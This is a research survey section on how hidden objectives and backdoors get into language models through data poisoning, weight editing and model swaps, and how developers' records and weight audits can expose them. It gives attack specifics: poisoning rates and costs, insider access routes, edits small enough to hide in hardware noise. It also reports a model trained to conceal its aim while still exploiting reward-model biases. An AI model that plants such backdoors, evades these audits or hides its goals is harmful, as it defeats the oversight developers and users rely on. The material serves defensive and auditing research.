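One obstacle is that a model may not store a goal in any single place. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as it wrote programs with several parts. To count as a goal, a signal had to appear before the action, allow different ways of carrying it out, and last until the action was complete. They found such a signal in the outputs of 122 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Copying these outputs into the model while it worked on a program in another language made it start the same operation, using different code, up to 96% of the time.

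The model could also read the task through other heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did the next part about as well as before, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. An editor who changed one set of heads might therefore find that others compensated, much as the maze network kept tracking the cheese through channels that nobody had identified.

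As it writes, the model also repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt and compares it with the code so far, and it doesn't seem to carry its goal forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made the 250 heads read a different task, the model switched to that task about 94% of the time. All of these were run-time changes. For a goal of this kind, the weights may contain nothing to edit except the general machinery for following instructions. A hidden objective can't depend on an instruction in the prompt, so the weights have to supply it, and the experiments don't establish how.

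Even after finding a goal or trait in a model's activations, an editor may not know which weights to change. In the persona-subspace study, removing the persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference, and 26.6% of answers were still misaligned. Goal-related information can also change while a model works. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model navigating a grid represented longer plans before it reasoned and mainly its next move afterwards.

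A model may correctly judge which action is best and still not act on that judgement. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained a simple readout to identify the best available action from a model's activations. They tested three language models on a grid and in a simulated online shop. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations on the grid, the readout was right but the model chose a worse action. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. A direction learned from how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions worked better, and helped raise one model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452. An editor could therefore make a model represent an outcome as good for its principal without making it act to bring that outcome about.

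A model's statements about its goals can also change independently of its behavior. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained the replicated model not to reveal its aim, it almost never admitted the aim under automated questioning, but it exploited the reward-model biases as much as before. Conversely, an edit might make a model profess loyalty to somebody without affecting its decisions. A model's answers about its aims are therefore weak evidence for both editors and auditors. Both would learn more by giving the model new tasks in which serving the suspected principal requires a different action each time.

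## The access each channel needs

Data poisoning requires write access to some of the data the developer will train on, but the attacker never has to see the model. Weight editing requires write access to a checkpoint and, in practice, read access too, because the attacker has to run the model to calculate the change.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attack routes mainly by whether the attacker has to be inside the company. Poisoning pretraining data needs no inside access, since much of that data comes from the public web. But the attacker doesn't control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer trains on it or what effect it has. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this indirect method can produce a sophisticated secret loyalty. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, because most of that data comes from private sources, but an insider can see the filters and prepare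 examples to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they expect developers to detect such changes easily, and they worry more about model swaps.

### Writing to the public web

Early poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get examples into a dataset. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images themselves. When a domain name on the list expired, anyone could buy it and serve different images to later users.

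At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a test on a private copy of that dataset, 1,000 altered images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, although the images needed suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Wikipedia had a similar weakness. It publishes periodic snapshots of its text for bulk download, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is made stays in that snapshot even if volunteers revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these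 figures.

Dataset maintainers have since closed some of these gaps. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. But in 2023, a user who rejected every mismatch would have lost two-thirds of one dataset, because 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes at all.

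Hashes help less with general web crawls, which supply most pretraining text and have no trusted original for comparison. Graf and colleagues used such a crawl for their 0.13% estimate for web comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. When they inserted comments into saved copies of those pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of an open corpus.

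The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments. Automated posting could easily handle that many, though defences against bots would raise the number of attempts needed.

The estimate may still be too low, because it uses the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, whereas the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether 250 comments of that length would be enough.

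Automated advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's websites, but crawlers that save a page's plain text don't capture the ads. Having a language model rewrite web text before training removes some kinds of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this eliminated nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

A good filter forces an outsider to plant many more poisoned documents, but these can still be a tiny share of the training data. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 1,000 times as many. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker facing this filter would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total.

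An outsider can poison training data without knowing the weights, but knowing the filters helps. Developers of open corpora publish their filters. At a closed company, read access to the filtering code would be valuable even to someone who couldn't change anything inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which foreign intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, study the company's filters and then poison public code repositories. They recommend keeping filters confidential and dividing the work on them between teams, but acknowledge that this slows the work and gives a few people unusual power over the process.

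### Vendors and post-training staff

Post-training datasets are much smaller, and Sanderson and colleagues had to alter only 90 examples to plant a backdoor. A person who can change that many examples doesn't need any access to the weights, and the developer pays for the training.

Some of the people who write and label these examples work for outside vendors. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine vendors' data especially closely, and call for research into ways for vendors to prove that nobody has tampered with it. A vendor's employee may not know how the developer will use the labels, and an attack's success can depend on that use, as it did with the swapped preference labels.

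Vendors' staff can also get access the developer never intended to give them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights.

A post-training engineer at the developer is better placed than a vendor to poison the data, because the engineer may be able to see the whole dataset, read the filters, start training runs and test the results. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less rigorously than web data because they expect poisoners to come from outside.

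According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, the company checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the public document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. These results are some evidence against widespread problems, but a sample could easily miss a hundred bad examples in a large dataset.

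Outsiders can reach post-training data in a few cases. If a developer trains on users' ratings, for example, a group of users could prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate those answers highly. Banerjee and Aarne mention this route as an exception to their rule that post-training attacks need an insider.

### When an edit can take effect

Write access to a checkpoint is useful only if the developer later loads the edited file. An ongoing training run updates weights in the processors' memory and doesn't reread saved checkpoints, so an edit to one checkpoint won't appear in the next. Overwriting the edited file with a clean copy also removes the change.

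The edit takes effect if the developer uses the altered file to restart an interrupted run, begin the next stage of training or serve customers. An edit to the base model has to survive all of post-training, while an edit to the final checkpoint has to survive further training only if the developer or a customer fine-tunes the model. Poisoned data has to be in place before the model trains on it, so an attacker who gains access after training has ended can only try to affect the next run.

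The end of training is also when a developer can most easily verify the file. A finished model has a fixed hash, which the developer can compare with the hash of the model it is serving. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is much harder during training, because the weights change too often to provide a stable reference. The check works only if somebody records the hash before an attacker can alter the file, and the attacker can't also replace the record.

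Edits to small models have cost under two dollars in language-model fees, but computing power is a bigger obstacle with a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Calculating and testing an edit would require running the model on many processors, and an insider would probably have to use the company's own. Swapping the model requires the same write access, plus enough computing power to fine-tune a private copy.

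### Open and closed weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, edit it and publish the result, but an outsider lacks write access to the copy that other people already use. The PoisonGPT team got around this by publishing its edited model under a lookalike name, but it still had to persuade people to download the wrong file. Those who did could in principle have compared it with the original, which remained available.

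The company that runs a closed model keeps the weights, so an attacker has to change them on the company's systems. A successful change could reach every customer of that model at once, and customers have no original weights to compare with the altered ones. Customers can also use a fine-tuning service, where they supply examples and the company trains a separate version of the model for them. Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo this way without seeing its weights, but the version that other customers used didn't change.

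### Five positions compared

The table lists what people in five positions would need to attack a closed model. Permissions differ between companies, so the entries for insiders describe the access typical of each job.

| Position | What they can change | What they can see | When they have to act | Computing power they need | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider publishing web text | Public pages that the developer may collect | Nothing internal | Before the crawl, often months before release | Very little | One |
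| Data vendor | The examples and labels it supplies | Its own part of the data | Before the developer trains on the data | Very little | One, if nobody reviews the work |
| Post-training engineer | Fine-tuning data, rewards and training settings | Datasets, filters and test results | Before or during a post-training run | The company's normal training run | One, or more if dataset changes need approval |
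| Person with write access to checkpoints | The weights, by an edit or a model swap | The weights | Before the developer loads the file, including after training has ended | Enough to run the model, or to fine-tune it for a swap | One, or more if weight access needs approval |
| Senior executive | Potentially any of these | Potentially all of these | At any stage | The company's | Probably several, if staff do the technical work |

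The executive's access comes more from authority than from technical permissions. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. But an executive who can't do the technical work has to involve people who can, and any of them might object. An engineer could act alone and attract less attention.

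AI agents could reduce the number of people an executive needs to implant a hidden objective. Anthropic said in early 2026 that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data. An agent with an engineer's permissions could make the same changes to data or weights that an engineer could, so rules that require a second person's approval would have to cover agents too.

### What developers say about insiders

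OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists protections for unreleased weights that include encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and a requirement that more than one person authorise access. The company also screens employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. The framework doesn't specify how many people must approve access, whether changing a file needs stricter approval than reading it, or how capable an insider these measures should stop.

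In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to end standing high-privilege access to model weights. Staff would instead get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and getting another employee's approval. The plans were for the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for more capable models, and the stated purpose of the access controls was to make it harder to take weights out of the company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) likewise describes the security goal as preventing people from illicitly obtaining weights.

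Controls against theft don't necessarily prevent editing. Limits on access help with both, but a block on copying files out of the company doesn't stop an insider from altering a file in place. Banerjee and Aarne similarly complain that the field as a whole has paid more attention to keeping weights secret than to keeping them unaltered.

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers most people who could edit or swap a checkpoint. Some controls still applied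 to them, but Anthropic didn't claim that ASL-3 would stop them.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access couldn't use its models to cause catastrophic harm much more easily. The argument should consider unauthorised modification of models, and the controls should bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

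By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether a deployed model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could expose a swap or edit made after approval, but not a change made before it, because the altered weights would then be the reference.

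Both companies' published descriptions of multi-party approval concern access to weights. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend it for dataset changes and deployment, which would require a post-training engineer to get a second person's approval. It would do less to restrain an executive who can choose or pressure that person. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then share it with the board and an independent trust, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted version.

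## Traces in logs, datasets and saved checkpoints

When access controls fail, a developer depends on records to find out what happened. Training a large model produces many of them, because engineers need them to restart, debug and repeat runs. A data manifest lists the files used for training, with their sources and hashes. Code commits show who changed the training program or the data filters, and access logs show which accounts read or wrote each file. The training program saves checkpoints and records the loss over the run, and the developer can store a hash of each checkpoint.

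| Record | Data poisoning | Weight editing | Model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Includes the poisoned files, if the developer logs all its data | No change | No change |
| Code commits | No change, unless the attacker also alters a filter or data script | No change | No change |
| Access logs | A write to the dataset by an insider, or nothing unusual if the poison came from the web | A write to a checkpoint | A write to a checkpoint, and perhaps a private training job |
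| Loss curve | Little visible change | A jump after crude damage, little change after a precise edit | Little change if the new model performs like the old one |
| Checkpoint hashes | Match | Don't match, if the developer stored them before the edit | Don't match, if the developer stored them before the swap |

Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, makes the loss rise sharply compared with the values logged for earlier checkpoints. A calculated edit like BadEdit's barely affects ordinary performance, so it is much harder to detect from the loss. Poisoning is also hard to detect from the loss curve, because one poisoned document hardly changes the average loss of a large batch.

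### Repeating the run

The most important difference between the two channels appears when somebody repeats the training:

1. A segment of training is a calculation. The starting weights, the data in order, the code and the random seeds determine the weights at the end, apart from small hardware effects.
2. Poisoned examples are part of the recorded data, so anyone who repeats the segment trains on them too and gets the same implant.
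3. The saved weights therefore agree with the record, and the repeat reveals nothing wrong. But the poisoned examples are still in the dataset, where an investigator can look for them.
4. An edit is in neither the recorded data nor the recorded code. Repeating the segment produces the unedited weights, which differ from the saved ones.
5. That mismatch is evidence of tampering even if nobody knows what the edit does.

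A model with a single weight, θ, makes this concrete. Suppose the developer saves three checkpoints, A, B and C, with one training step between A and B and another between B and C. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the training example x:

θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − x)

Clean examples have the value 0 and a poisoned one has the value −1. An edit subtracts 0.20 from a saved checkpoint. An auditor repeats each step from the weight saved at the start of that step.

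| Case | Saved A | Saved B | Saved C | Auditor's B | Auditor's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Poisoned example between B and C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Edit to B, after which training continues | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | **0.90** | 0.63 |
| Edit to C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | **0.81** |

The bold figures are mismatches. The poisoned run has none, although the poison changed C. The edit to B causes a mismatch only between A and B. The next step starts from the edited weight, so an auditor who repeated only that step would find no mismatch.

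This argument depends on the record being complete. If an insider trains the model on examples that the manifest doesn't list, or deletes examples from the dataset after training, rerunning the recorded training produces weights that differ from the saved ones, just as it would if someone had edited the weights directly. If the recorded training code performs the edit, the rerun reproduces it, and the evidence is in the code.

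### Hashes and signatures

A hash stored when the training program writes a checkpoint can expose a later edit without the expense of repeating training. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, because producing one requires a secret key. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against model swaps is to sign checkpoints and verify the origin of the weights at each stage of development.

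In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) suggest also using hashes to check a whole run, by confirming that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next and that the final weights match the finished model. They haven't implemented this check, but it requires only the stored hashes. In the example, it would expose the edit to B if the program had recorded 0.90 at the end of one step and 0.70 at the start of the next.

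An auditor who has repeated an entire training run can use a hash tree to quickly find where the two versions diverge. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer and the auditor each store their checkpoint hashes in a tree, in which every parent is a hash of its children. If the top hashes differ, the two parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds of comparison.

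A hash doesn't show that the recorded training produced the file, so an auditor still has to repeat that segment of training to find a change made before the file was hashed.

### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way for a developer to convince an outside auditor that a model came from particular data. The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints. The auditor repeats selected segments and calculates

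error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the checkpoint saved at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's own result. The error is close to zero for an honest segment. For the edit to B in the example, it is 0.20 / [½(0.10 + 0.30)] = 1.

Repeating every segment of training would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues use less demanding tests to choose which segments to repeat. One measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints to detect unusual jumps. Another checks whether a checkpoint fits the data it was supposedly just trained on better than other text, as models briefly do. If it doesn't, the record is probably false. With a 1% sample of the data, their new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

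In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text. The extra data produced a visible jump in the weights, and repeating the training on that segment confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions of data or small changes to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the data isn't known in advance.

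Later work has tried to catch smaller deviations. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses insider attacks, where the auditor could be the supervisor of the person running the training. The auditor repeats single training steps but updates only the model's last layers, which can take a third as long as the original step. On language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, this exposed undeclared poison in most models once the poison made up about 10% of a batch. That is a high concentration compared with the pretraining attacks that succeeded with 250 documents.

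In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) sent the same training segments to several cloud providers and compared the resulting models. When half the providers each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The method assumes that the providers don't collude. Inside one company, the equivalent would be a second computing cluster that the suspected insider can't control.

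Random spot checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than a single change. If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the training segments are false, repeating ten randomly chosen segments gives a 65% chance of catching at least one false one, and repeating 29 gives a 95% chance. But in the runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, repeating ten segments would catch a single altered one only 1.5% to 12% of the time. An insider needs to change the weights only once, so a developer would do better to choose segments using access logs and hash mismatches than to choose them at random.

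### How much hardware noise can hide

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, even without tampering, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different graphics processors split and order sums differently, and the discrepancies grow over many training steps.

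An auditor therefore has to allow some difference, and an edit smaller than that tolerance can go undetected. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in an honest repeat. For a small image classifier, it ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment of training. Their models had at most about 500,000 weights, so these figures can't be applied directly to a frontier model.

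Comparing weight matrices one at a time would also expose a ROME-style edit that a single total difference might miss. Suppose a model has 100 weight matrices, each with ordinary noise of size 1, so the total noise is √100 = 10. An edit of size 5 to one matrix, at right angles to the noise, raises the total difference only to √125 ≈ 11.2, but it raises the difference within that matrix from 1 to √26 ≈ 5.1.

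*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients at the saved and repeated checkpoints, and examines the whole distribution of differences instead of a single total. Su and colleagues measured honest variation on ten types of graphics processor, and their limits wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps in the main tests. Five auditors, each checking 5% of a run, would add 14.3% to the computation the run requires. Su and colleagues also found that checks based on total weight distance grew looser as the repeated segments lengthened, and that some targeted manipulations passed them.

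Another option is to remove the noise. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at higher precision and log certain rounding decisions, which the auditor then copied when repeating the training. This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, so even a one-bit change would show. The largest model tested had 117 million weights. Su and colleagues estimate that this approach would need more than 1,100 times as much storage as theirs.

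Most of these experiments altered the training process instead of applying a calculated edit like ROME's. Nobody appears to have measured how such an edit compares with hardware noise in a frontier training run.

### Tracing a behaviour to data

A developer who finds a suspicious behaviour may want to know which training examples caused it. Many attribution methods start from the formula for a training step. If r is the unwanted reply and z is a training example, one step on z changes the loss on r by approximately

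−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(r)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on r falls and the reply becomes more likely. Ranking the training examples by the dot product of the two gradients should put the ones that contributed most to the reply near the top.

Older gradient methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples can fail completely on backdoors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on 5,000 clean examples plus 5% poison. Only 4% to 8% of the 250 examples these methods ranked highest were poisoned, while random selection would give about 5%. The paper's own method, RepT, combines the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt with a gradient at the start of the reply. More than 99% of its top 250 examples were poisoned, probably because poisoned prompts share a trigger that affects the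 internal vector. But RepT needs an example of the triggered behaviour, so it can only explain backdoors that investigators already know about.

Attribution is harder when the behaviour is broad and the training examples are narrow, as might be the case with a hidden objective. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace harmful replies from broadly misaligned models to the insecure code that had made them misaligned. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Guessing would rank a randomly chosen insecure example above a secure one 50% of the time. The insecure example received a higher attribution score 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

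The method is fast enough for real datasets. It processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight processors. But if the Mistral figure held for a dataset of that size, the method would only narrow the search for poisoned examples, because about 127,000 clean examples would, on average, rank above a poisoned one.

Searching the dataset for the behaviour itself can also fail. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response that never appears in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the poisoned examples responsible for a known behaviour as an open problem, though they expect it to be easier than filtering out every kind of poison in advance.

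### Tracing a change to a person

Finding out who edited the weights is a more ordinary security investigation. The edit happened between the last hash that matched and the first that didn't, and the access log lists the accounts that wrote to the file in that period. Few accounts should have write access. The log doesn't record what the edit does, so an investigator has to learn that by examining the model.

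An investigator may know what a poisoned example trains a model to do without knowing who planted it. A manifest can record a web page's address and the time of collection, but the page's author may be anonymous. For data from a vendor, the records may identify only the company. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and change applied to the data, which would help show whether the poison was in the original files or was added during processing.

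Even a clear log may show only which account made a change, not who was using it. An outsider may have stolen an engineer's credentials, or an AI agent may have acted with the engineer's permissions. Someone who poisons data can also deny intent more easily, since careless labelling could produce a hundred bad examples. A checkpoint that doesn't follow from its recorded training is harder to explain as an accident, although an unlogged restart or manual repair could cause the same mismatch.

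### Missing and unreliable records

All of this depends on records that developers may not keep. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history could include the weights, gradients, data batch, random seeds and loss at every training step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. Su and colleagues calculated that saving just 25 million weights at each of a million steps would take about 100 terabytes. Saving them every 2,000 steps would reduce this to about 50 gigabytes but lengthen each repeated segment.

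Without a record of the training data, a developer can't search it for poison, trace a behaviour to its source or repeat the run. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for audits in which the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, so the auditor has to recover the trigger from the model's weights alone. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data. Its author expects audits of the finished model to be insufficient without such tracking, and suspected, in January 2026, that frontier companies couldn't yet reliably prevent model swaps.

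Records are also weak evidence against the person who administers them. Somebody who can rewrite a checkpoint, its stored hash and the access log can make all three match. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage in which data can't be changed once written. A developer can also give an outside party the top hash of a hash tree during training, which commits the developer to every checkpoint in the tree without revealing the weights. An executive could still order staff to stop keeping records, but couldn't change a hash that an outside party already holds.

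## Traces in the model itself

If the training records are missing or an insider has altered them, an auditor can still examine the finished model. The traces an auditor can find depend on how the attacker implanted the objective and whether an earlier copy of the model exists for comparison.

### One backdoor, planted both ways

Wang and colleagues at Shandong University planted the same backdoor in two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using data poisoning for one and direct weight editing for the other. The model sorted news articles into four categories, and the backdoor made it label any article containing the trigger as sports news. For the first copy, they fine-tuned the model on data that included poisoned articles. For the second, they gave GPT-6 Astra the weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. Astra had no articles to work from, and it couldn't run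 the model or calculate gradients.

Both versions started from a copy that Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on clean articles. The table shows how many weights each step changed.

| Step | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary articles | Untriggered articles wrongly labelled sports | Weights changed | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning of the original model | 0.94% | 94.79% | 0.70% | 494,032,259 | More than 99.99% |
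| Poisoned fine-tuning of the clean copy | 100% | 94.02% | 1.25% | 493,250,673 | 99.84% |
| Astra's edit of the clean copy | 100% | 94.50% | 0.95% | 119,300 | 0.02% |

Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight whether or not the data contains poison, so an auditor who compares the checkpoints from before and after training will see a large difference either way. To isolate the effect of the poison, the auditor would need another model trained on the same data without it, which requires knowing which examples to leave out. An edit made after training has ended is much easier to detect, because no weights should change after that point.

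Two small image classifiers showed the same contrast. In one, Astra's edit changed six of about 235,000 weights, while poisoned training changed 91%. In the other, the edit changed 0.75% of the weights and poisoned training changed more than 99.99%.

The results were less clear when Wang and colleagues trained adapters instead of the full weights. Clean training changed 69.16% of the Qwen model's weights, and further training on poisoned data changed 96.66%. The two runs started from different weights, and full fine-tuning showed no such gap, so the higher figure isn't a reliable sign of poisoning.

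Some edits change more weights than Astra's. Tencent's Hy4, another language model in the study, changed 11.3 million weights in the Qwen model, or about 2.3%, and its backdoor didn't work. A ROME edit can alter all 67 million entries of one matrix in GPT-J, about 1% of the model. The arrangement of the changes is a better clue than their number.

### Reading an edit from the weight difference

An auditor with a clean copy of the model can subtract the original matrix from the edited one. For a ROME edit, the difference has rank one, and every row is a multiple of C⁻¹k. Ordinary training is very unlikely to change one matrix this way and leave the rest of the model untouched.

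The difference also contains information about what the attacker edited. In the earlier two-number example, the difference had rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and C was the identity matrix, so the shared direction was the edited key, (1, 0). With the other version of C, whose rows were (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), the shared direction would be (0.676, −0.432), and multiplying it by C gives the edited key again. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses this to score each candidate subject by the angle between its key and the edited one. The auditor needs an estimate of C and a list of candidates that includes the edited subject.

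Comparing a model with a clean copy is harder if someone has fine-tuned the model since the copy was saved, because the difference then includes the fine-tuning as well as any implanted edit. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, still recommend comparing any published model with the base model its maker says it came from. They point out that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the edits they studied change a few groups of weights by a large amount.

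### Detecting and reversing edits without a clean copy

An edit can leave traces that are detectable without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ROME to insert single false facts into four models, then tried to recover and undo the edits using only the altered weights.

To identify the false answer from an edited matrix, they trained other weights in the same layer of the model. They placed 600 edited matrices with known false answers in the model, one at a time, and adjusted those other weights until the model output the false answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. The adjusted model could then usually output the false answer for matrices that weren't used in training.

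To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ measures the strength of one piece, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. An edit has to override what the model learned in training, so it tends to be strong and appear among the first few pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues deleted the first 11 to 15 pieces, depending on the model, and kept the rest.

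| Model | False answer identified from the weights | Original answer restored | False answer still given after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The repair did little visible harm to the Llama models, which scored about as well on six language tests as the edited versions. But the method worked best on the oldest model in the group, so it may work less well on current ones.

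Both techniques assume that the auditor already suspects an edit. To tell edited from unedited weights, Youssef and colleagues deleted different numbers of pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Edited copies of GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations per passage, while the unedited model averaged 1.37. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the count would classify a single model correctly.

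Youssef and colleagues' main tests also involved only one false fact at a time. They report that their approach extends to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and batches of edits, but they didn't test it on a backdoor like BadEdit's, which spreads many key-value pairs over three layers.

### The Lazarus edits

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested detection on backdoors. Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons that normally contribute almost nothing to a model's output. When the trigger appears, these neurons make an AI agent issue a command the attacker chose. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the attack's core idea in February 2026.

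Rewriting seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with eight billion weights made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. The edit was fitted to only 23 examples. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights was harder to edit, with a success rate of 51.0% using 23 examples and 83.7% using 2,393. These figures measure what the models predicted in recorded agent sessions, not what an agent did when acting freely.

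Ordinary testing revealed little about the edits. On a test of terminal use, the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues then assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones and tried two ways to tell them apart without using a clean copy of the model. In the first, they gave a language model one checkpoint at a time, with no hint about the trigger, the command or the edit's location. The language model had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the checkpoint before answering "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

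The second approach was a statistical detector that combined five measurements of how unusual a neuron's weights were. Three came from the theory behind the edit, and the other two from studying how language models had found edited checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

| Method | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged |
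|---|---|---|
| Detector, all five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Detector, three measurements from theory | 80.0% | 9.7% |
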